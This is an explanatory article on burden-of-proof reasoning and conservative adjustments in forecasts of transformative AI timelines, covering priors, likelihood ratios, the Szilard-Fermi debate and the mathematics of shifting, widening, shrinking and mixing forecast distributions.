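# Burden of Proof and Conservative Adjustment in Forecasts of Transformative AI

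## What burden-of-proof reasoning means in forecasting

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who forecast its arrival often publish a later date than their own calculations give. In 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published 2030 as his date for a milestone in automated coding, although his model gave December 2028. He later explained in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he chose the later date because of "unknown unknowns".

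A burden of proof is the amount of evidence a claim needs before it displaces the default belief. Forecasters usually appeal to one when they make a conservative adjustment, which moves a forecast away from a striking result and towards the default. The default here is roughly that the next decade will look like the last one. Compared with that, an early date for transformative AI sounds "too wild", to use Karnofsky's phrase from *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), and a forecaster who partly shares that reaction may adjust the forecast before showing it to anyone. For AI timelines, this usually means a later date. Whether the later date is also more accurate depends a good deal on why the forecaster made the adjustment, and forecasters make conservative adjustments for several different reasons.

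### Reading a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. It is easiest to write as a list of cumulative probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| By the end of | Chance that AI has reached the milestone |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 24% |
| 2033 | 40% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2045 | 70% |
| 2060 | 82% |
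| 2085 | 90% |

The median is the date at which the right-hand column reaches 50%, which is the end of 2036. The 10th percentile is the end of 2028 and the 90th is the end of 2085. The last 10% covers every later date and the possibility that the milestone never comes. The distribution is lopsided, since the median is eight years after the 10th percentile but 49 years before the 90th. Most timeline forecasts have this shape because the milestone can't arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late.

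Forecasters often publish just a median and an "80% interval", which normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) give Lifland's median as 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. So the forecast people cite as "2030" also includes roughly a 10% chance of 2026 or earlier.

The most likely single year (the mode) is around 2029 or 2030, six or seven years before the median. In the table, those two years together gain 14 points, or about 7 a year, and no other stretch gains as much per year. Confusion between the mode and the median affected coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its coding milestone arrives in 2027, which was one of the most likely years in its authors' models but earlier than their medians. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have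 changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median when the group released a new model. Part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics.

The milestone matters as much as the date. Lifland's 2030 date is for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The group has since switched to the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Neither milestone is transformative AI, but the group treats both as steps toward it.

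One more quantity comes out of the table with a little arithmetic. The hazard rate is the chance that AI reaches the milestone in a given year if it has not done so before. The table puts 6 percentage points on 2028, but 4 points have already gone by then, so the hazard rate for 2028 is 6/96, or 6.25%. Between the end of 2060 and the end of 2085 it is much lower. Of the 18 points that remain in 2060, 10 are still there in 2085, and a constant yearly rate $h$ has to satisfy

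$$(1-h)^{25} = \frac{10}{18},$$

which gives $h \approx 2.3\%$. A falling hazard rate is a reasonable thing to believe. If decades of effort have failed, the problem is probably one of the hard ones. (It isn't compulsory. A forecaster who expects investment to keep growing might have the rate rise for a while first.)

### Starting points and model outputs

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives to a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. Forecasters often set a prior by picking a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and looking at how often the claimed outcome happened in those cases. For example, someone who hears a founder say her company will be the next Google can start from the fact that almost no startup becomes anything like Google, and then ask what is different about this one.

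The reference class is fairly obvious for startups but not for transformative AI. A forecaster could compare transformative AI with other ambitious research goals, or with other technologies that transformed the economy, or could treat the coming decade as one more in a long run of decades without it. These classes give different priors, and nothing in the historical record settles which to use. So whether an AI forecast looks extraordinary depends on which class it is compared with.

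The author then builds a model, usually a simulation. They give each uncertain input, such as how fast AI abilities are growing or how good they must get, a range of values, run the calculation many times with different draws, and collect the arrival dates. The distribution of those dates is the model output. It follows from the author's assumptions, but the author need not believe it. The all-things-considered forecast is what the author believes after allowing for everything the model leaves out.

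Some omissions from a model are deliberate. Lifland and Jurkovic's models assume no large-scale war or pandemic, no government slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption, and their all-things-considered forecasts then take geopolitics and the wider economy into account. Other omissions are ones nobody has noticed yet, and their effects are harder to estimate. A conservative adjustment appears in the difference between the model's forecast and the all-things-considered forecast, so readers can see its size only if the forecaster publishes both.

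### Three reasons for a later date

Suppose the model output looks too early. A forecaster might move it for any of three reasons, and people tend to run them together.

Burden of proof in the strict sense applies when a claim is improbable before the evidence is considered. This improbability is a fact about the world, so it would remain even if the model had no bugs. A low prior should hold the forecast back until the evidence is strong enough to overcome it. But the forecaster has to check whether her forecast already includes that prior. If she started from a low probability and then updated it on the evidence, pushing the date back again because the claim sounds extraordinary counts the same improbability twice.

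Another reason to adjust a model's forecast is that the model may be wrong. Lifland adjusted for this reason, giving some weight to the possibilities that the thinking behind the model was confused, that its framework was poor and that it missed some factors. But a mistake could have made the date too early or too late, so the possibility of error alone justifies only a wider distribution. Moving the median requires some argument that the mistakes are more likely to go one way. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic later found that a bug in their code had exaggerated how much early AI tools would speed up research, and fixing it moved the median of one of their models about nine months later. Correcting for omissions can instead move a forecast earlier. The AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's January 2026 median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was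 about a year and a half earlier than his model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the broader economy.

The third reason is that projects usually take longer than planned, which clearly favors a later date. A planner lists the steps, estimates how long each will take and adds up the estimates, and any steps missing from the list can only add time. How much this should move an AI forecast depends on how the forecaster got the date, as Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods show.

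Their simpler method extends a trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Ordinary delays in past AI research have already slowed that trend, so they are in the slope, and an extra allowance for them would be double counting. (The finishing line is another matter. Lifland's estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, so there is plenty of room for error there.)

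Their other method starts from the date at which AI saturates a benchmark of research tasks, lists the gaps between that and the real job, estimates the months needed to cross each gap, and adds them. That is very close to a project plan. *Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, and so keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. It replies that this has happened before (people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well), but that with most earlier benchmarks it was clearer in advance that solving them would fall far short. The list of gaps might therefore be better this time, but people who make a list are badly placed to judge what is missing from it.

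The last entry on the list is "other" gaps, included to cover unknown unknowns. Lifland gave it 5.5 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 30, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months. An unlisted step is both a flaw in the model and a cause of delay, so a later adjustment for model error could count the same delay twice. A forecaster who has already allowed for unlisted steps inside the model should add time afterwards only for something else, such as the chance that adding up gaps is the wrong approach altogether.

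### Two meanings of "conservative"

Forecasters tend to call a later date the conservative one. For a scientist, being conservative means not asserting more than the evidence supports. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that this habit consistently leads scientists to err towards less alarming predictions, because they demand more evidence for dramatic or alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones. Among their examples is the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, while the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. However, the panel's first report predicted more warming than followed. A writer at RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, is unconvinced by the thesis as a whole and thinks the examples show a preference for effects that scientists can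 quantify over effects they can only describe. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a poorly understood mechanism that could make things much worse is both alarming and hard to quantify.

For someone whose job is to guard against a danger, being conservative means assuming that the danger may come soon. An engineer who designs a flood wall conservatively plans for more water than she expects. The logic is about costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger arrives by some date, $C$ the cost of preparing for it, and $L$ the loss that preparation would prevent. Preparing is worth it on average when

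$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a danger would cause a loss a hundred times the cost of preventing it, a probability just above 1% is enough to justify prevention, even though the danger is unlikely.

For a forecast of dangerous AI, these two meanings imply opposite adjustments, because a later median is the cautious claim but an earlier one is the cautious basis for planning. Authors don't always say which they mean. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, is a prominent voice for short timelines and spends much of his time warning about the danger. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, he used the scientist's sense when he wrote that he should "err on the side of caution", which for him meant somewhat longer timelines. Lifland and Jurkovic apply "conservative" to both earlier and later dates within a few paragraphs. They call it conservative to count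 a benchmark as solved at a score of 1.5 when its estimated ceiling is 1.67, which makes the solving date earlier, and then describe another group's forecast as overly conservative because it seems too late to them.

The best-known conflict between the two meanings arose in New York in early 1939, in a disagreement about the nuclear chain reaction. The account comes from one of the parties, the physicist Leo Szilard, who recorded it on tape around 1960. His editors transcribed the tapes with very light changes for Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), so the wording is his, but he was recalling events from about twenty years earlier.

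By December 1938, Szilard had given up on chain reactions, which he had been thinking about since 1933, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Germany had found that uranium atoms split in two when they absorb a neutron. If the fragments gave off enough new neutrons, those could split more uranium, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi, another physicist there, passed on the proposal.

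Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that nobody should call a chance of that size remote "if it means that we may die of it". He did not dispute the figure, and his objection is the inequality above with a very large $L$.

In the passage that people quote, Szilard next recalls that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought the conservative thing "was to play down the possibility that this might happen", and Szilard thought it "was to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions". *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a historian's account of the episode, prints the same words, adding only a bracketed note that "this" is the chain reaction. Some retellings are looser. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*,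 which applies the story to the debate over AI risk on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds after Rabi's reply that Fermi reconsidered. Szilard reports no such change at that meeting, and in his account the disagreement began that day and lasted.

Fermi had a physical reason for doubt. According to Weart, it seemed unlikely that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. Fermi's later recollection, *The Genesis of the Nuclear Energy Project*, describes physicists that January discussing fission as a power source "in semi-jocular earnest", which suggests that his attitude was common. Experiments could also test this doubt. Szilard rented a gram of radium with money borrowed from a friend, and in March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them with a different apparatus. The Columbia physicists estimated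 about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The true value is about 2.5.

The doubters had a better case about the bomb itself than they usually get credit for. Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French team working on fission all thought that an atomic bomb was many years off, if it could be built at all. Weart judges that they were entirely correct about the bomb as physicists then pictured it, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. But they had not seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, or making plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. By the spring of 1940 physicists had worked out that both methods were possible, and in this case the omission meant that a bomb could be built sooner than the doubters had expected.

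## When an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence: the probability argument

A forecaster who applies a burden of proof in the strict sense relies on the old maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim began as an argument about miracles in the philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. Hume argued that a sensible person believes a witness's report of a miracle only if it is less likely that the witness is lying or mistaken than that the miracle happened.

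Hume asks for less evidence for events that merely lie outside our experience than for miracles, which contradict it. His example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thinks he "reasoned justly", since he had only ever seen liquid water and needed strong testimony to think otherwise. A footnote adds that the prince had never seen water in a cold country, so his experience didn't contradict the reports. Transformative AI looks more like frost than like a resurrection. It has never happened, but nobody has observed an economy with machines that can do most human work, so past experience counts against it only by analogy.

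Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the maxim's later history. In the early nineteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs, and defined an extraordinary event as one from a class with very few members, such as drawing the single odd-coloured ball from an urn of a million. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the modern wording famous in 1979, while discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Sagan also put the burden of proof on whoever makes the proposal. He never defined "extraordinary", and Deming blames this for a good deal of later misuse, where people apply the word to anything most of their colleagues don't believe.

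### The maxim in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Write $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

The odds of a claim after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal its odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior probability of 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it only to about 9%.

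| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 |

"Extraordinary evidence" is evidence with a large likelihood ratio, which means it must be improbable if the claim is false. Even an impressive result is weak evidence if it was likely either way. Suppose AI benchmark scores have a 99% chance of rising next year if transformative AI is ten years away, and a 70% chance if it is fifty years away. Rising scores then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, and increasing the 99% to 100% would barely change it.

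Evidence with a ratio of about 99 is common. *Strong evidence is common*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who tells you that she can juggle. Few people can, but you would normally believe her. Weaker pieces of evidence can also add up to strong evidence, because their ratios multiply if they are independent. Two pieces with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100. The need for independence causes problems in AI forecasting. If scores on two benchmarks rise together because the same companies trained the same models on similar tasks, their combined ratio is smaller than the product of their separate ratios.

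### What makes a claim extraordinary

In the formula, a claim is extraordinary only if it has a low prior, and a claim can sound strange without having one. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* uses the old classroom claim that the air you breathe in now probably includes some molecules from Caesar's last breath. This sounds absurd, but the article proves it with textbook facts and a bit of arithmetic.

Large consequences don't make a claim extraordinary. *Extraordinary claims*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone offering to sell you a house in San Francisco. You would want a third party to check the title because so much money is at stake, even though it isn't improbable that someone owns a house there. High stakes lower the prior probability only if events with large consequences are also rare, as disasters usually are.

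The same article favors priors based on how things work over priors based on surface regularities. Physicists who know how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light should expect it to warm the atmosphere, and the fact that summers in some imaginary country have never averaged above 30°C should hardly change that expectation. In AI forecasting, this distinction applies to arguments both for and against rapid change. "The economy has never grown by 30% a year" is a surface regularity, and so is a straight line on a chart of AI progress, unless someone can explain what keeps it straight.

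Deming goes further and would call a claim extraordinary only if a mass of observations contradicts it exactly. He is right that millions of falling stones are no evidence against aeroplanes, since stones have no engines or wings. But he adds that the old failures stop counting altogether if even one condition differs from the earlier trials, which is hard to accept. Under that rule, no new invention would start with a low prior, even though most proposed inventions fail. Hume's treatment of the prince is more sensible because it gives analogy some weight.

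The quick reaction "that's absurd" also works by analogy. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) lists three situations in which it misleads people. They may have a calculation that ought to override it, as with a helium balloon, which rises when most things fall. They may have abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, that they can't bring themselves to weigh against it. Or they may be judging a period so distant that things will look different on the surface, which he thinks is normal over fifty years. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares by promising that radio would carry a human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd.

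That conclusion is stronger than his examples can support. As a commenter pointed out, he chose them from the absurd-sounding things that came true. His conclusion depends on how often such predictions come true. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Saying "I don't know", taken as 50%, gets a penalty of 0.69 whatever happens. Calling a prediction absurd, if that means giving it 1%, gets a penalty of 0.01 when the prediction fails and 4.61 when it comes true. So "absurd" does worse on average than "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding predictions come true. If 10% come true, the average penalty is 0.69 for saying 50%, 0.47 for saying 1%, and 0.33 for saying 10%. An absurd-sounding forecast may well deserve a low prior, then, but a forecaster needs a track record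 before making it as low as 1%.

### One forecast under two descriptions

Someone asked for the probability that AI will outperform human experts by 2035 may say 5%, because it sounds like a revolution. Asked whether a trend that has held for fifteen years will hold for nine more, the same person may say 60%, because that sounds like business as usual. Now suppose she also thinks that if the trend holds, AI will probably outperform experts, with a chance of 70%. Writing $A$ for the revolution and $T$ for the trend,

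$$P(A)\;\geq\;P(T)\times P(A\mid T)=0.6\times0.7=0.42.$$

Her 5% and her 42% describe the same future, so at least one of her three numbers has to change. (All of these figures are invented.)

Probability theory doesn't determine which of her numbers she should change, but if she keeps the 5%, she has to lower at least one of the others. She can lower her confidence in the trend to about 7%. Or she can lower the probability that the trend, if it holds, leads to the outcome to about 8%, by arguing that AI will keep improving at whatever the trend measures and still fail at experts' real jobs. She can also lower both by less. Doubting the trend and doubting that it leads to the outcome are separate claims about AI that need different evidence, and calling the forecast extraordinary doesn't make either claim.

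Knowing nothing about when transformative AI will arrive does not give a person a neutral prior. She might divide the future into "before 2036" and "later or never" and give each half the probability. Or she might divide the coming century into decades and give each a tenth, which makes arrival in the first decade one-fifth as likely. Both divisions give their parts equal probability, so she needs some fact about technology or history to choose between them.

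### Why doubt turns into delay

The probabilities in a timeline forecast, including the probability of "never", must add up to 100%. Suppose a forecast gives a 24% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, and the forecaster decides that the evidence justifies only 12%. The other 12 points must go to later years or to "never", because the 12% covers every date through 2030. If the median was after 2030, it will either stay the same or move later, depending on where the points go.

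So a sceptic who doubts that AI will arrive soon ends up forecasting that it will arrive later, even with no positive reason to expect it in, say, the 2050s. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), adds that most surprises would delay AI, since pandemics and nuclear war interrupt supply chains, though he grants that some would speed it up. He also says that the higher a forecaster's probability is, the further unknown factors should move it towards 50%. Moving towards 50% would lower a forecast of 90% for AI by some date but raise a forecast of 10%, so this isn't on its own an argument for later dates.

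The claim that the trend will stop soon also needs a prior, which limits how far doubt about the trend can push back a forecast. The forecaster who kept her 5% did so by cutting the trend's chance of lasting nine more years to 7%. If the trend is equally likely to stop in each year, that implies a hazard rate of about 25% a year. At that rate, a trend would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving its first fifteen years. This comparison is somewhat unfair to her, since people remember the trends that lasted and forget the ones that ended early. Still, she needs some reason to think this trend has become more likely to stop. There may be a good one. For instance, if the trend depends on spending that grows much faster than the economy, it has to slow when the money runs short, and she can try to estimate when that will be.

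### When the claim is itself evidence

Most people encounter forecasts of transformative AI as testimony from somebody who has studied the question and says it will happen soon. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that a person's sincere assertion of an extraordinary claim is strong evidence for it, because people rarely make such claims without good reason.

An urn example like Laplace's shows when the probability argument works. An urn holds balls numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that someone drew number 79. The prior probability of 79 was one in a thousand, but after the report it is 90%. A mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the 999 numbers that were not drawn, so a false report of 79 is very unlikely, and the likelihood ratio is 8,991. Suppose instead that 999 of the balls are black and one is white, and the same witness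 reports a white ball. The prior is still one in a thousand, but the only mistake he can make about a black ball is to call it white. The likelihood ratio falls to 9, and the probability that the ball was white is about 0.9%. In a third version the balls are numbered again, but the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one out of every nine of his false reports. The probability that 79 was drawn is then about 7.5%.

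Testimony for an early AI date is therefore weaker evidence if error or self-interest often produces such forecasts. Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* suggests asking why a claim has come to your attention. His example is Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. The only reason to consider the plan is that a government proposes to spend $500 billion on it, and he thinks people's fear of contradicting the ruler is enough to explain that. He admits that this reasoning is uncomfortably close to dismissing people by guessing at their motives, which he hates and thinks always fails.

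Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which part of the formula the maxim concerns. For Yudkowsky it applies whenever the prior is very low. For Hanson it applies whenever people too easily claim more than their evidence supports, which is a fact about the likelihood ratio. Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* (2007) puts both effects into one calculation. A claimant wants to estimate $y$, the logarithm of the size of the next disaster. Large disasters are rarer, so the prior falls off as $e^{-vy}$, and the claimant sees a noisy signal $s$ whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$. His best estimate is

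$$z=s-v\sigma^2,$$

which is the signal with a deduction for the rarity of large disasters. What he announces is $z'$. It is too high by an average amount $b$, because bigger claims attract more attention, and it also contains random mistakes with variance $c^2$, because he isn't perfectly rational. The audience's best estimate is then

$$z'-b-vc^2.$$

(Hanson's post has standard deviations where the algebra needs variances, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

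The claimant has already made the deduction $v\sigma^2$, so the audience corrects only for attention-seeking and sloppiness. If the claimant is guilty of neither, they should accept his estimate. The correction is the same size for an enormous claim as for a modest one. That result depends on the shape of the prior, and Hanson acknowledged that other models might give different results. He suspected that attention-seeking matters more in practice than sloppiness, but said that he had not shown it.

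Hanson's own later reasoning about UFOs shows how much depends on the rate of false reports. Out of more than 100,000 reported sightings, he guessed that at least a thousand were both dramatic and hard to explain, and he put substantial weight on real devices made by secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson dismissed honest error, the usual explanation, with almost no argument. That objection seems right, because a small rate of strange mistakes among billions of people will produce thousands of sincere and puzzling reports. Thorstad then asks for extraordinary evidence for other claims, including very rapid growth in AI, on the grounds that most observers regard them as extraordinary. This is a weaker argument, because a majority can find a claim extraordinary merely because it is unfamiliar.

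### Who studies the question

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, worries about a selection effect that would operate even if everyone were honest. He is writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI, but the argument also applies to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. People who find the case for AI risk silly on first hearing don't spend years refuting it, so the people who stay produce most of the arguments, answer the common objections, and come away feeling that they win every debate. A colleague he quotes compares them to Christian apologists, who outnumber full-time anti-apologists and feel the same way. But the colleague also notes that defenders of evolution once built up a similar archive of replies to creationists, and they were right, so winning the available debates is weak evidence in either direction.

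Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people study the case for early transformative AI, and that each has a 30% chance of being convinced if the case is sound and a 5% chance if it isn't. Either way, some of them will almost certainly be convinced and write about it, so the existence of convinced experts has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But if you choose one of the thousand at random and find her convinced, the ratio is 6. The useful evidence is the share of people convinced among all who studied the case, including those who lost interest, and the published arguments don't report it.

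Selection weakens testimony much more than it weakens measurements that anyone can repeat, though Sempere notes that it also affects which evidence comes to light. Selection does not always favour dramatic claims. Brysse and colleagues describe a reluctance among climate scientists to sound alarming, which would filter out alarming forecasts.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Return to the claim with a 1% prior and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The posterior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose the forecaster looks at her 50%, feels that so extraordinary a claim can't be that likely, and applies the 1% prior again:

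$$\frac{1}{99}\times 99\times\frac{1}{99}=\frac{1}{99}.$$

She is back at 1%, as if she had never seen the evidence. If she did this every time, she would need a likelihood ratio of 9,801 to reach even odds.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's output already includes the sceptical prior. If a model extends a trend and has no branch in which the trend stops, its output is conditional on the trend continuing, and its author still needs to account for doubt about the trend. Sempere proposes doing this by asking how likely the model is to be roughly correct and what the probability would be if it isn't. A model might instead include a 30% chance, based on the record of past technologies, that the trend stalls. Its output would then already reflect that doubt, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

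## How an adjustment changes the median and the rest of the forecast

Suppose a model gives a median of 5 years for the arrival of transformative AI, and its author wants to publish a median closer to 11. She can adjust the forecast in several ways, which could put the probability of arrival within three years at 13%, about 1% or zero. Readers can't tell from the published median which of these probabilities her forecast implies.

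In the examples below, which are all invented, the model's output is lognormal. This means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The log standard deviation is 0.7, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait is within a factor of two of the median, between 2.5 and 10 years. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/5)}{0.7}\right),$$

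where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The table gives the results of four adjustments to this forecast, in years from now.

| Adjustment | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12 | 23% |
| Add a delay of 6 years | 8.0 | 11.0 | 18 | 0% |
| Double the log standard deviation | 0.8 | 5.0 | 30 | 36% |
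| Shrink towards a prior median of 50 years | 5.1 | 10.7 | 22 | 1.4% |
| Mix equally with a sceptical forecast | 2.6 | 11.8 | 161 | 13% |

### Adding a delay or widening the spread

Adding a fixed delay of $d$ years replaces $F(t)$ with $F(t-d)$, so every percentile moves $d$ years later. This is the right adjustment if the model left out a step that takes a known time and that nobody can start early. It implies too much certainty if the reason for adjusting is general doubt, because a six-year delay rules out arrival in the next six years.

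If past estimates have overrun in proportion to their length, multiplying every date makes more sense. Doubling the dates in the example gives a median of 10 years and a 10th percentile of 4.1 years. Either adjustment needs some record of overruns to justify it. Yudkowsky gives this kind of reason for moving his own AI dates "a little further out", saying he has noticed that events run slower than his guesses.

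A forecaster who thinks the model is too sure of itself can widen the distribution around the same median:

$$F_{\text{new}}(t)=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/5)}{0.7c}\right),\qquad c>1.$$

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses a similar spread parameter for combined forecasts, and suggests values of 1 or more when the individual forecasts are too narrow. In the example, $c=2$ leaves the median at 5 years but raises the chance of arrival within one year from about 1% to 12%. Widening a forecast out of modesty therefore makes both very early and very late arrival more likely. The average wait increases from 6.4 years to 13.3, because the late dates move much further from the median than the early ones can.

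### Shrinking towards a prior

Shrinking treats the model's median as one noisy measurement and the prior as another, and averages them. On log-years, with prior median $m_0$ and log standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and model median $m$ and log error $\sigma$, the new median satisfies

$$\ln m_{\text{new}}=\frac{\ln m_0/\sigma_0^2+\ln m/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\sigma^2}.$$

Each source gets weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Take a prior median of 50 years with a log standard deviation of 1. If the model's log error is 0.7, its precision is $1/0.49\approx2.04$ against the prior's 1, so it gets about two-thirds of the weight. The result is

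$$\ln m_{\text{new}}=\frac{3.91+2.04\times1.61}{3.04}\approx2.37,$$

or about 10.7 years. If the model's log error is 1.4, its precision falls to 0.51 and the median becomes about 23 years. The model's central estimate is the same in both cases. Only its reliability has changed.

Charity evaluators face the same problem when a rough calculation makes a project look extremely good. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues for adjusting such estimates towards a prior, against donors who would act directly on an explicit formula. Even an unbiased estimate can need this adjustment, because an extreme estimate is more likely than a middling one to be partly the result of luck.

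Shrinking makes the forecast narrower. With the model's log error at 0.7, the combined log standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3.04}}\approx0.57,$$

which is smaller than either source had alone. That is correct for two independent measurements of the same thing, but it is an odd way to express doubt. The author started with a 23% chance of arrival within three years and, after becoming less sure of her model, now has 1.4%.

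Averaging the two sources into a single confident peak also ignores how much they disagree. Their medians differ by a factor of ten. If both sources' stated uncertainties were accurate, a gap at least that large would occur only about 6% of the time. A reasonable person might conclude that one source is wrong, without knowing which, and a single peak between the two medians doesn't represent that belief.

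### Mixing with a sceptical forecast

Mixing does represent it. The author gives weight $w$ to a sceptical forecast $G$ and the rest to the model, and averages their probabilities at every date:

$$H(t)=(1-w)F(t)+wG(t).$$

Suppose the sceptical forecast has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, so that $G(t)=1-e^{-0.01t}$ and its median is 69 years. Solving $H(t)=0.5$ numerically gives the medians below, and the other columns come from the same formula.

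| Weight on the sceptical forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 110 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 11.8 | 161 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 179 | 23% |

The first 0.3 of weight moves the median by two years, and the last 0.1 moves it by more than eight. The 10th percentile moves by less than a year across the whole table.

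Increasing the weight $w$ on the sceptical forecast delays the median much more than the 10th percentile, because the model can contribute at most $1-w$ of the probability and contributes nearly all of that within about 15 years. With $w=0.3$, the model can contribute up to 70 percentage points, so the combined forecast passes 50% while the model's contribution is still rising quickly. With $w=0.5$, the model can contribute at most 50 points, and the last few accumulate very slowly. With $w=0.6$, its maximum is 40 points. The median is then 20 years, by which time the model has contributed 39 points and the sceptical forecast, which adds at most 0.6 points a year, has contributed 11. With $w=0.7$, the median is 34 years. The 10th percentile requires only 10 points, which the model can contribute early at any of these weights.

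The median's sensitivity to the weight has a formula. If $m$ is the median and $f$ and $g$ are the two forecasts' probabilities per year at that date, then

$$\frac{dm}{dw}=\frac{F(m)-G(m)}{(1-w)f(m)+wg(m)}.$$

The denominator is the rate at which probability accumulates at the median. When it is small, the median has to move a long way to cover one more percentage point of probability. Each extra percentage point of weight on the sceptical forecast moves the median about two weeks at $w=0$, six months at $w=0.5$, and about fifteen months at $w=0.6$.

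Hardly anyone can tell whether they trust a model 50% or 40%, but in this example that difference moves the published median from 11.8 years to 20.1. The chance of arrival within five years falls only from 27% to 23%, and the most likely time of arrival stays around three years from now at every weight in the table. Two forecasters with these medians would look far apart in a headline, but they would agree fairly closely about the near term.

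### How likely is it that the model is wrong?

The usual justification for mixing is a formula for model error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply it to scientific assessments of catastrophes, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let $X$ be the event, $A$ the proposition that the argument in the assessment is sound, and $q$ the chance that it is unsound. Then

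$$P(X)=(1-q)\,P(X\mid A)+q\,P(X\mid\text{not }A).$$

An assessment gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of an event $X$ given that the assessment's argument $A$ is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

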